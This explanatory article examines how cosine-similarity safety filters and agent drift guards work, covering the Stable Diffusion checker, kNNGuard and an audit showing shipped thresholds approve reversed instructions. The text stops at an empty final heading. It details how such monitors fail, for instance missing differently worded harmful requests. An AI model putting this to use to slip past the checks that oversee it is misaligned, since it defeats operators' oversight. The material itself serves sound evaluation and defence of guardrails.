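# How far cosine similarity can be trusted in safety classifiers

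## How a similarity-based safety filter works

A similarity-based safety filter screens text or images by comparing them with stored examples, called anchors, which together form the reference bank. A neural network called an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, known as its embedding. The filter then measures how closely the direction of this vector matches those of the anchors' embeddings, usually with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. When the similarity reaches a fixed threshold, the filter blocks the input if the anchors represent harmful content, or lets it through if they represent safe content.

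Developers place such filters around language models and image generators mainly because they run quickly, need little computing power and are easy to update. The alternative is a guard model, which is trained to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports that guard models in production typically have 7 to 12 billion parameters, delay every request, and need new data and retraining when the policy changes. The operator of a similarity filter can change its policy by changing the anchors. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi ran their filters on a single laptop and reported that searching thousands of stored vectors takes under a millisecond. Encoding the input takes longer than the search.

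### From text to vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each a number. The encoder uses this number to look up a starting vector for the token. Its layers then adjust each vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "shoot" gets a different vector near "camera" than near "rifle".

That leaves one vector per token, but a filter needs one per text, so the next step is pooling, which reduces the token vectors to a single vector. Mean pooling averages them coordinate by coordinate. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question-answering, uses it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder that produces 384 numbers per text and, in the study's set-up, cuts off everything after 256 tokens. Other systems use the vector of a single token. The trained classifiers in *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen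 and colleagues, 2026) use a special token that represents the full sequence, and one branch of kNNGuard, the filter that Ronchetti audited, uses a language model's internal state at the last token. With each method, a five-word text and a two-hundred-word text produce lists of equal length, so they can be compared, but the pooled vector no longer shows what each token contributed.

Images go through the same process with a different encoder. CLIP, the model behind many image filters, has an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP's developers trained the two together on matching pairs of images and texts, so that an image and a fitting description receive similar vectors (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026, *Disciplined Diffusion*). A filter can therefore compare an image with an anchor made from words.

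### Cosine similarity

For two vectors a and b the definition is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Suppose an anchor has the embedding a = (1, 2, 2) and an input has b = (2, 1, 2). The dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Both vectors have length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. Another input, c = (2, −2, 1), gives 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 and stands at a right angle to the anchor.

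Doubling b to (4, 2, 4) doubles both the dot product and the length of b, so the cosine is still 16/(3×6) ≈ 0.89. Because cosine depends only on direction, many systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, so that the dot product equals the cosine. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, here 0.11, so close pairs have small values.

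Whether 0.3 counts as high depends on what unrelated inputs score. One baseline is the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions. If the space is rotated so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The coordinate itself averages zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. For d = 384 that is 0.051, and about 95% of random pairs fall between −0.10 and 0.10.

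Real embeddings do not behave like random directions, so even unrelated texts can have cosine similarities well above zero. *From Small to Large* measured a chance baseline by comparing models' outputs with a randomly chosen other question from the same medical benchmark. The average cosine was 0.100 for answers and 0.209 for reconstructed questions, whereas random directions would have averaged almost exactly zero. Some of that excess reflects real similarity, because all the texts concern medicine. With a different encoder, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.40 between explanations for unrelated questions, even though a check had found little anisotropy (the concentration of embeddings' variance in a few directions). A cosine of 0.35 would be very unlikely for random vectors but is typical of unrelated explanations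 in that study. Anyone building a filter needs to measure this background similarity for their own encoder and kind of text to set a meaningful threshold.

### Four designs

The plainest design looks only at the closest anchor. In vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that inspects each request and picks a model to answer it, an operator writes a rule as a few reference texts and a threshold θ. The program embeds the request, takes its cosine with every reference text and keeps the highest. The rule fires if

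max cos(input, anchor) ≥ θ

so a single close anchor settles the matter, however far away the rest lie. For jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules) Liu and colleagues offer a variant with harmful and harmless anchors. It subtracts the highest similarity to a harmless anchor from the highest similarity to a harmful one and fires when the difference reaches 0.10, the default. An input that scores 0.62 against the harmful set and 0.58 against the harmless set passes; one that scores 0.62 and 0.40 does not. The subtraction removes whatever background similarity the two sets have in common, which is useful given how far from zero that background can be. The variant can also take the largest difference over all of a user's messages in a conversation, so that one bad turn is enough.

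A centroid filter replaces the anchors with their average. Rzepka and colleagues built one for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They embedded 86 questions on the subject and averaged the vectors. The filter refuses any query whose cosine with that average falls below a threshold T, which they chose for the best accuracy on the same 86 questions plus 86 off-topic ones. This takes very little computation, since each query needs only one comparison, but an average suits a compact subject better than a scattered one. If a topic has two anchors, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and an input identical to one of the anchors scores only 0.71 against it.

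kNNGuard, by contrast, holds a vote. Its reference bank contains 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. For a new input the filter computes the cosine distance to all 100, keeps the 13 nearest (k = 13) and gives each a weight of one divided by its distance. The risk score is the weight of the rejected neighbours as a share of the total, a number between 0 and 1. With k = 3 the sum fits on a line: a rejected neighbour at distance 0.2 has weight 5, two allowed ones at 0.4 and 0.5 have weights 2.5 and 2, and the score is 5/9.5, or 0.53. The single rejected example outweighs the two allowed ones because it is closer. Ronchetti describes the same vote for both of kNNGuard's branches, sentence embeddings and a language model's internal states. It has one property that a plain threshold lacks, for better or worse: there are always 13 nearest neighbours, so an input that resembles nothing in the bank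 still receives a score.

The remaining design trains a classifier on the embeddings. Rzepka and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that searches for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on the embeddings of their 172 questions. Training produces a constant and a weight for each coordinate, which the classifier uses to determine which side of the boundary a new query falls on, without comparing the query to stored examples.

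Closest-anchor, centroid and nearest-neighbour filters all decide by cosine, while a trained classifier learns its own rule for scoring the same vectors. On unit-length vectors, a linear classifier's score is also a cosine with some direction, scaled and shifted. But training sets that direction from labelled data and can give near-zero weight to coordinates unrelated to the label, whereas a cosine with an anchor uses every coordinate as the encoder produced it. A classifier's success on a set of embeddings therefore shows that the vectors contain the information, but not whether a cosine threshold can detect it. Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches by training a small network to rearrange CLIP's text vectors so that harmful and harmless prompts separate better, then comparing neighbours by cosine.

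### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list filter has anchors for content its operator prohibits and blocks any input close to one of them. An allow-list filter has anchors for content the operator permits and blocks any input that isn't close to any of them. The export-control gate is an allow-list filter because its 86 questions describe the permitted subject. kNNGuard's bank contains both kinds of anchor.

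An unwanted input gets past a deny-list only if its similarity to every anchor in the bank is below the threshold. An allow-list lets it through if its similarity to just one anchor, or to the centroid, is above the threshold.

Random directions give a rough idea of how much each type of list lets through. In 384 dimensions, a threshold of 0.5 is nearly ten standard deviations above the average similarity between two random directions, so the region around any one anchor covers a tiny share of all directions. A deny-list therefore allows almost the whole space, while an allow-list blocks almost all of it. Embeddings of real texts are much closer together than random directions, but a request unlike anything in the bank still passes a deny-list and fails an allow-list. As a result, deny-lists miss some harmful requests, and allow-lists refuse some legitimate but oddly phrased questions.

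An encoder error has opposite effects on deny-lists and allow-lists. If the encoder gives high similarities to nearly everything, a deny-list blocks harmless inputs and an allow-list admits unwanted ones. A test result for one kind of filter therefore does not apply to the other, even with the same encoder and threshold.

### Where such filters serve

The obvious uses of similarity-based filters are prompt screening, as in the jailbreak rule of vLLM Semantic Router, and topic gates, such as the one for export controls. The filters also serve as less visible checks inside agent systems, programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps and rewrites its own instructions along the way. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists several of these checks, with the thresholds their developers shipped.

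| Gate | Question it settles | Threshold (cosine similarity) | What a high score does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production agent system | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? | 0.60 | Approves the rewrite |
| Answer grader in LlamaIndex | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 | Accepts the answer |
| Semantic cache | Can a stored answer serve this new question? | 0.80 | Reuses the answer |
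| Redundancy filter in LangChain | Does this document repeat another? | 0.95 | Drops the document |

LlamaIndex and LangChain are widely used toolkits for building applications on language models. The drift guard, the grader and the cache are allow-lists with very few anchors, often only one, so a wrongly high score lets an error through. The redundancy filter works like a deny-list, so a wrongly high score removes a document that somebody may have needed. A cache that returns the answer to a different medical question does the same kind of harm as a failed check, although few people would call a cache a safety filter.

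Frias also searched public code by keyword and found 36 places that looked like such gates. Of the 11 that Frias read, 9 compared a cosine with a constant, and the constants ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The survey shows that the pattern exists in shipped software and that its settings vary widely, but Frias does not estimate how common it is because the survey had no sampling frame.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

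In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions, for anyone to download. It came with a deny-list filter, which therefore reached a very large number of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as a safety classifier, included by default, with parameters that users could readily adjust. The code is public, and Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023) implements the whole mechanism in little more than a hundred lines.

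The checker runs after the model has produced an image. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a vector, and the program computes the cosine between that vector and each of 20 stored concept vectors. Seventeen of these represent unwanted concepts and three represent "special care" concepts, and each has its own threshold. The program checks the special-care concepts first. If the image's cosine with any of them exceeds its threshold, the program adds 0.01 to the image's cosine with each unwanted concept, which has the same effect as lowering those concepts' thresholds by 0.01. It then flags the image if any of the unwanted-concept scores exceeds its threshold. For example, if an unwanted concept's threshold were 0.200, an image with a cosine of 0.195 would be flagged for that concept only after a special-care match. A special-care match alone doesn't cause the program to flag an image.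 In one version of the routine, the program replaces a flagged image with a black one.

This is the closest-anchor design with a separate threshold per anchor. According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign images. The function that computes the scores is named "cosine_distance" but returns the similarity, so a developer who trusted the name would reverse the decision. Zhang and colleagues make a similar error in their formula for filters of this type, which discards a prompt when its similarity to an unsafe concept is *below* the threshold, although they describe the rule correctly in the text. A developer can quickly check the sign by testing one known harmful and one known harmless input.

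The code does not show what the 17 concepts are. Hugging Face user natolambert wrote in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the model's documentation, that the developers hid the concepts on purpose to make reverse-engineering less likely and set the weight for each concept by hand. A commenter on the addition asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detects besides nudity. Because the concepts are secret, outsiders can find out what the filter covers only by testing it.

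### Counting the errors

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) studies how to steer image generators away from inappropriate content. Schramowski chose not to use the checker for measurement because of its high false-positive rate, but called it suitable for warning users and withholding images. Both judgements can be right because the two uses tolerate different errors. Telling these errors apart requires four counts, shown below with invented figures for a filter that has processed 1,000 inputs.

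| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 93.5%. It is not very informative for these inputs, because a filter that flagged nothing would reach 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of harmful inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs correctly passed. The filter scores 87.5%, the average of 80% and 95%, while one that flagged nothing would score 50%.

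Neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on how common harmful inputs are, but the operator's workload does. If only 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, the same filter catches 8 of them and raises about 500 false alarms. For an allow-list, Rzepka and colleagues report a refusal rate, which is the share of off-topic queries that their gate turned away. This is recall with "off-topic" in place of "harmful".

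These figures each apply to a single threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful inputs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 against a deny-list, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The harmful input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ronchetti reports AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, which is reasonable in research, but AUROC does not show how well a deployed filter works at the threshold it uses. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter in this example would catch none of the harmful inputs, and its AUROC would still be 0.67. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmful inputs tend to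 score lower than harmless ones, so a filter that blocks high scores does worse than chance over its range of thresholds.

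## What training makes cosine similarity mean

The cosine formula works for any two lists of numbers, but the encoder's training determines whether a high cosine means that two texts share a topic, answer the same question or serve the same purpose. Anyone building a filter needs to know which kinds of text the training placed close together, and whether it constrained the cosines at all.

### Contrastive training

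Most current encoders learn from pairs of texts through contrastive training. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a Google encoder for text, images, audio and video. Each training example contains a query, such as a question, and a text that fits it, called the positive, such as a passage that answers the question. Training raises the cosine between the two and lowers the query's cosine with other texts, called negatives.

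Training runs on batches of examples, and most negatives come from the batch itself, where each query's positive is also used as a negative for the other queries. The program skips only exact duplicates, and nobody checks that the remaining texts are unrelated to the query. Many examples also come with hard negatives, which look like a good match but are wrong. Schechter Vera and colleagues also push queries away from other queries and positives away from other positives, so that the two kinds of text don't end up in separate parts of the space.

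In simplified form, the loss for a query q with positive p and negatives n is

loss = −log [ e^(cos(q, p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(q, p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q, n)/τ) ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a small constant that the developers choose. Suppose τ is 0.1, the positive has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and two negatives have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3. The three terms are e^8 ≈ 2,981, e^6 ≈ 403 and e^3 ≈ 20. The positive's share of the total is 0.876, which gives a loss of 0.13. The training program then adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to reduce the average loss over the batch. The push on each negative is proportional to its share of the total, so the negative at 0.6 gets about 20 times the push of the one at 0.3. This is why hard negatives matter: texts that are already far from the query teach the encoder almost nothing.

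Only the differences between cosines affect this loss. If all three cosines rose by 0.15, to 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45, every term would grow by the same factor and the loss would stay at 0.13. Contrastive training therefore teaches an encoder to rank texts but does little to fix the general level of its scores. The temperature determines how big the differences must be for the loss to be low. With a positive at 0.80 and a single negative at 0.75, the positive's share is 62% at a temperature of 0.1 and 99.3% at 0.01. At the lower temperature, an encoder can reach a very low loss even if all its cosines fall in a narrow band. Schechter Vera and colleagues add small penalties on the cosines of positives and hard negatives to make the scores more suitable for thresholds, but a developer can't assume that other encoders were trained this way.

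### Topic, relevance and intent

The choice of pairs determines what the ranking means. In search data, a positive is a passage relevant to the query. For the question "How do phishing emails fool people?", a page that warns employees and a page that instructs criminals are both relevant. Most other passages in a batch are about different subjects, so an encoder can usually pick out the positive by subject alone. It therefore learns little about how to distinguish someone who wants to spot phishing from someone who wants to commit it. If it gives their questions a high cosine similarity, it is working correctly for search, but the score is a poor measure of intent.

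Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this limitation is widespread in the field. Developers train encoders mainly on search data, sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, and pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. A typical pair of the last kind is "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick". Literal content is enough to label nearly all of these pairs, so they give the encoder little training in implied meaning, attitude or social context.

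To test the consequences, Sun and colleagues ran encoders on seven datasets about implied meaning, political stance and social bias. A baseline that represented each text only by the tokens it contains averaged 62.2% accuracy, against 44.8% for random guessing. Eight encoders of the smaller, traditional type averaged between 64.8% and 69.8%, and three built from large language models averaged between 73.5% and 75.2%. On implicit hate speech, the dataset closest to a safety filter's work, the baseline scored 59.6% and the best encoder 67.1%. Sun and colleagues call the gains over the baseline marginal. This is fair for the smaller encoders, which filters often use for their speed, but the larger ones gained up to 13 points on average and up to 30 on political bias. The tests also included classification tasks, so these accuracies don't show how well a cosine threshold would do.

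An encoder's cosines may depend on more than its training pairs. For most of its training, EmbeddingGemma 2 learned to reproduce the vectors of a larger encoder, Gemini Embedding 2, so its cosines partly reflect the larger model's training. Contrastive loss replaced this copying only in the final stage, which covered about 600 billion of 2.9 trillion tokens. EmbeddingGemma 2 also takes a short prefix that describes the task, such as search, and the same sentence gets a different vector under a different prefix. A filter should therefore embed its anchors and inputs with the same prefix unless the encoder's documentation says otherwise.

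Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions from each coordinate, so a shared subject can account for most of the score. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) transformed a set of older word vectors so that many coordinates matched recognizable themes. After the transformation, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. A single coordinate, labeled "spectrum", contributes 0.296 of that, and the next largest contributes 0.030. Stretching a coordinate increases its contribution, so the cosine depends on the scale of every coordinate, which some kinds of training leave undetermined.

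### The rescaling argument

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for matrix factorization, a method that recommender systems use to predict what people will like. The model gives each user and each item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose one model gives two films the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user the vector (2, 1). It predicts 2 + 1 = 3 for the first film and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0. A second model has the same vectors, except that the first coordinate of both films is multiplied by 3 and the user's first coordinate is divided by 3. The films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.8, so the films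 appear very similar instead of unrelated.

Whether training permits such a change depends on regularization, a penalty that developers add to the prediction error to prevent overfitting. Let X be the table of which users consumed which items, B the matrix of item vectors and XA the matrix of user vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

| Training minimizes | Effect of rescaling |
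|---|---|
| ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² | None, so the cosines are arbitrary |
| ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) | Changes the penalty, so the cosines are fixed |

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the upper objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Multiplying the columns of A by some factors and dividing the columns of B by the same factors leaves that product unchanged, so the objective has the same value for every such scaling. The lower objective penalizes the user and item vectors separately. In the film example, the squared lengths add up to 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 before the change and about 21.4 after it, so the original vectors have the smaller penalty. Rotating all the vectors together still leaves the lower objective unchanged, but rotation doesn't affect cosines.

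If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one of the permitted scalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that three moderate scalings of the same solution produced very different patterns of cosines between items. The lower objective guarantees a unique answer, but they leave open whether that answer is the best measure of similarity.

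Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because developers combine several kinds of regularization and each may affect the scales differently.

### Encoders trained on cosines

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the trouble comes from training with one measure and comparing with another. Contrastive encoders such as CLIP scale their vectors to length 1 before computing the loss. The loss then depends on the cosines, so a rescaling that changes them generally changes the loss too. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't help, because cosine ignores length and the stretched films would still have a cosine of 0.8.

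Bouhsine's formal proof has a small gap. It assumes that no rescaling can keep all the items at length 1, but stretching one coordinate and shrinking another sometimes does. Scaled to length 1, the two films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 keeps both at length 1 and raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because that film's length would grow to 1.22. An encoder places a wide variety of texts on the same sphere, so Bouhsine's reply holds in practice.

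The original warning still applies to filters that take vectors from models without such training, as Bouhsine accepts. The language-model branch of kNNGuard is an example. Ordinary training to predict the next token doesn't compare a model's internal states by cosine, so only testing can show whether cosine similarity between those states is useful.

Part of the argument still holds for encoders trained on cosines. The same cosine can mean different things in models that perform equally well. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) measured these differences in six widely used encoders, using 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark and rescaling their human similarity ratings to run from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The Spearman correlation in the table compares each encoder's ranking of the pairs with the human ranking and equals 1 when the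 two rankings are identical.

| Encoder | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

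E5 has the best ranking but nearly the worst results at a threshold of 0.8. Its developers trained it at a temperature of 0.01, the setting that allows an encoder's cosines to fall close together. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating between 0.189 and 0.763, depending on the encoder. A developer who replaces the encoder but keeps the old threshold may therefore end up with a very different filter.

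Search training raises the cosine between queries and their matching passages, but a prompt filter usually compares one prompt with another. If the training data included few pairs of matching queries, the encoder was rarely trained directly to give similar embeddings to two prompts that ask for the same thing.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually check an encoder's cosines on semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks, sets of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the Spearman correlation between cosines and ratings, often multiplied by 100. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, tested 26 encoders on samples from ten such datasets. The best, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, averaged 88.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model prompted to rate the pairs directly, scored 88.5, which is a statistical tie. A small encoder, Jina-v5-Nano,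 came close with 212 million parameters and a score of 87.0. Scores varied more between datasets than between these models. The best encoder score was 94.9 on the STS Benchmark but only 69.5 on a collection of multilingual news articles.

These scores are about as high as people achieve. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had human annotators rate pairs from existing benchmarks and scored them in the same way as 13 encoders. On four English datasets, the annotators averaged 83.1 and the best encoder 88.5. This is weak evidence that encoders judge similarity better than people do, because the correlation between annotators was only 0.58 to 0.77 and each dataset contributed just 30 to 50 pairs. With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.90. On the one Arabic dataset, the human annotator scored 67.5 and the best encoder 40.9, so English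 results don't show how well a filter will work in Arabic.

A published score may not carry over to a different set-up either. E5-Mistral-7B scored 85.9 on the English datasets in *HUME* but averaged 49.8 in *The Embedder's Dilemma*. The difference in datasets probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and settings such as the task prefix or pooling method could also contribute. Developers can catch such problems by running a standard benchmark on their own installation before building on it.

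The ratings cover only part of what a filter needs. Spearman correlation measures only order, so an encoder can do well even if it scores every pair above 0.7. It can also gain credit by ranking paraphrases above unrelated sentences, which is easy, while a filter's hard cases lie close to its threshold. Cosine may barely change when a small edit reverses a sentence's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their cosine from 0.96 to 0.98.

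Similarity means different things even in different sets of human ratings. Tacheny fitted curves to convert each encoder's cosines into STS Benchmark ratings. The average error was between 0.013 and 0.039 on new pairs from that benchmark, but rose to between 0.064 and 0.140 on two datasets whose annotators had rated how related the sentences were. One plausible reason is that sentences can be closely related without saying the same thing, although the datasets also contain different kinds of sentences. A moderator has to judge whether two requests deserve the same treatment, which is different from both similarity and relatedness. "How do I get into my own locked car?" and "How do I get into someone else's locked car?" are closely related and similar in content, so the pair could reasonably get a high rating even though a moderator may need to treat the two requests differently. A good STS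 score is therefore a reason to shortlist an encoder, but only labelled requests can show whether it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Frequent words

Older research found that cosine can also be misleading for particular words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, an influential language model from 2018, on about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled each pair by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. The researchers computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word and counted 0.8 or higher as "same meaning". Among the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54% of the pairs "same meaning", but only 25% had a cosine of at least 0.8.

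The effect remained when they controlled for the number of meanings a word has, its part of speech and whether its form was identical in both sentences. It also appeared in a second dataset, with pairs of different words and finer human ratings. They explain the effect by how widely BERT spreads a word's vectors. In a sample of 39,621 words, the more frequent a word was, the wider the region its vectors tended to cover (correlation 0.62), so two uses of a frequent word tend to lie further apart. A simple correction for frequency raised the share of variation in human ratings that their model explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

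Applying these numbers to a modern filter would be a mistake, because Zhou and colleagues compared vectors for single words, whereas filters compare vectors for whole texts, and BERT's original training didn't include a cosine objective. The six encoders in Tacheny's study overstate similarity overall rather than understate it, but Tacheny doesn't break that result down by word frequency, so it's unclear whether the frequency effect persists. If it does, a deny-list would be more likely to miss harmful requests in everyday words than equally harmful ones in rare technical terms. A developer can check by paraphrasing the same requests in common and in rare vocabulary and comparing their scores against the anchors.

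## Testing whether the score follows meaning or wording

Replacing "withhold" with "administer" reverses the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". A faithful restatement, such as "Anyone with a tight chest must not receive the trial medicine", shares only "the" and "chest" with the original. Frias argues that people generally reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of its words.

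Frias measured lexical overlap as the number of distinct tokens that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. In texts written the natural way, reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. If cosine similarity follows wording more closely than meaning, a drift guard will pass reversals and flag faithful rewrites, and a deny-list will block harmless questions that use an anchor's vocabulary and miss harmful requests worded differently.

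### Building matched pairs

An ordinary test set can't show whether the score follows meaning or wording, because the two change together. Matched pairs separate them by combining each decision (same or opposite) with each level of word overlap (high or low). The table shows four variants of the anchor sentence "Keep the side gate locked while the dog is outside", with invented cosines.

| Decision | Variant | Overlap with anchor | Cosine (invented) |
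|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Keep the side gate locked when the dog is outside. | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Opposite | Keep the side gate unlocked while the dog is outside. | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Same | When our pet plays in the yard, bolt that entrance. | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Opposite | When our pet plays in the yard, unbolt that entrance. | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The anchor and the "unlocked" variant have ten distinct words between them and share eight, so their overlap is 8/10. The anchor and the "bolt" variant have 18 distinct words between them and share only "the", so their overlap is 1/18.

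Without this design, a test writer would probably use the "unlocked" sentence as the reversal and the "bolt" sentence as the restatement. The reversal scores 0.88 and the restatement 0.75, so the AUROC is 0 and the encoder seems to score reversals above restatements. But at equal overlap, the sentence with the same decision always scores higher (0.95 against 0.88, and 0.75 against 0.62), so the AUROC within each overlap level is 1. This imaginary encoder does distinguish the decisions, but a single threshold can't fully separate them, because any cutoff low enough to accept the "bolt" sentence also accepts the "unlocked" one.

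A developer can build such a test by collecting anchors in the style of the deployed system, writing four variants of each, and computing the overlaps before running any encoder. The overlap check matters because pairs meant to have equal overlap may not have it. In Frias's first, handwritten set, such pairs averaged 0.721 for one decision and 0.520 for the other. Frias discarded that design and generated new variants, matching the overlap separately for each anchor.

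The same pairs also provide a control. When the developer holds the decision fixed and compares pairs with high and low word overlap, almost any working encoder should score the high-overlap pairs higher. If it doesn't, the installation or the test is probably faulty, and the results on meaning are unusable.

### Frias's audit

Frias applied the design to nine encoder configurations built from seven models. The test had 80 pairs, half about whether two hypotheses mean the same thing and half about whether a rewritten instruction imposes the same constraint as the original. Each half used ten anchors with four variants each. Each comparison has 18 results, one for each configuration on each task.

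| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Naive: low-overlap agreements against high-overlap reversals | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the others |
| Balanced: same against opposite decision at equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Control: high against low overlap with the decision fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. The balanced comparison used the same encoders and most of the same sentences, so the near-total inversion came from the choice of pairs. The control shows how strongly cosine responds to wording, but the size of the effect depends on the large gap between the two overlap levels. When Frias compared pairs with a much smaller difference in overlap, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.93.

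Encoders differed widely on the balanced comparison. The configuration from the production system Frias audited scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is no better than guessing. It used only the first 256 coordinates of its encoder's vectors, but using all of them gave 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening doesn't explain the failure. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, scored 0.79 to 0.90 when separating complete reversals from paraphrases at an overlap of about 0.72.

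With wording overlap held fixed, reversals moved the vector more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. This contradicts the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation. Frias held a version of that belief during the study, after finding that reversals moved the vector less than restatements in 180 of 180 comparisons, but those comparisons didn't separate the effects of wording overlap and meaning.

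### The shipped thresholds

A score that ranks pairs well at equal overlap can still filter poorly, because a deployed filter applies one threshold to pairs with every level of overlap. The best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264. Frias tested five thresholds taken from public code, toolkit defaults and a vendor's advice, and examined the production drift guard separately at its own setting.

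| Cosine threshold | Where it comes from | Errors on Frias's texts at this setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.40 | Code that controls agents' memory | Counted only in the overall result |
| 0.60 | Production drift guard | Missed all 56 changes of meaning |
| 0.80 | LlamaIndex answer grader; semantic cache | The grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers |
| 0.85 | Vendor's advice for detecting drift | Counted only in the overall result |
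| 0.95 | LangChain redundancy filter | Dropped 20% to 90% of documents that disagreed with another |

The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 across 90 combinations of nine configurations, two tasks and the five thresholds other than 0.60. Each task had 20 pairs with the same decision and 20 with the opposite one, so the median corresponds to 21 correct decisions out of 40, while random guessing would average 20. The best combination got 28 right. Choosing a threshold on labelled data can improve on these figures, but balanced accuracy was still 0.05 to 0.15 lower with a single cutoff than with a separate cutoff for each level of overlap.

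None of the four component test suites that Frias inspected contained a pair with similar wording and opposite decisions, so a component would pass them even if it approved every reversal.

### The drift guard that never fired

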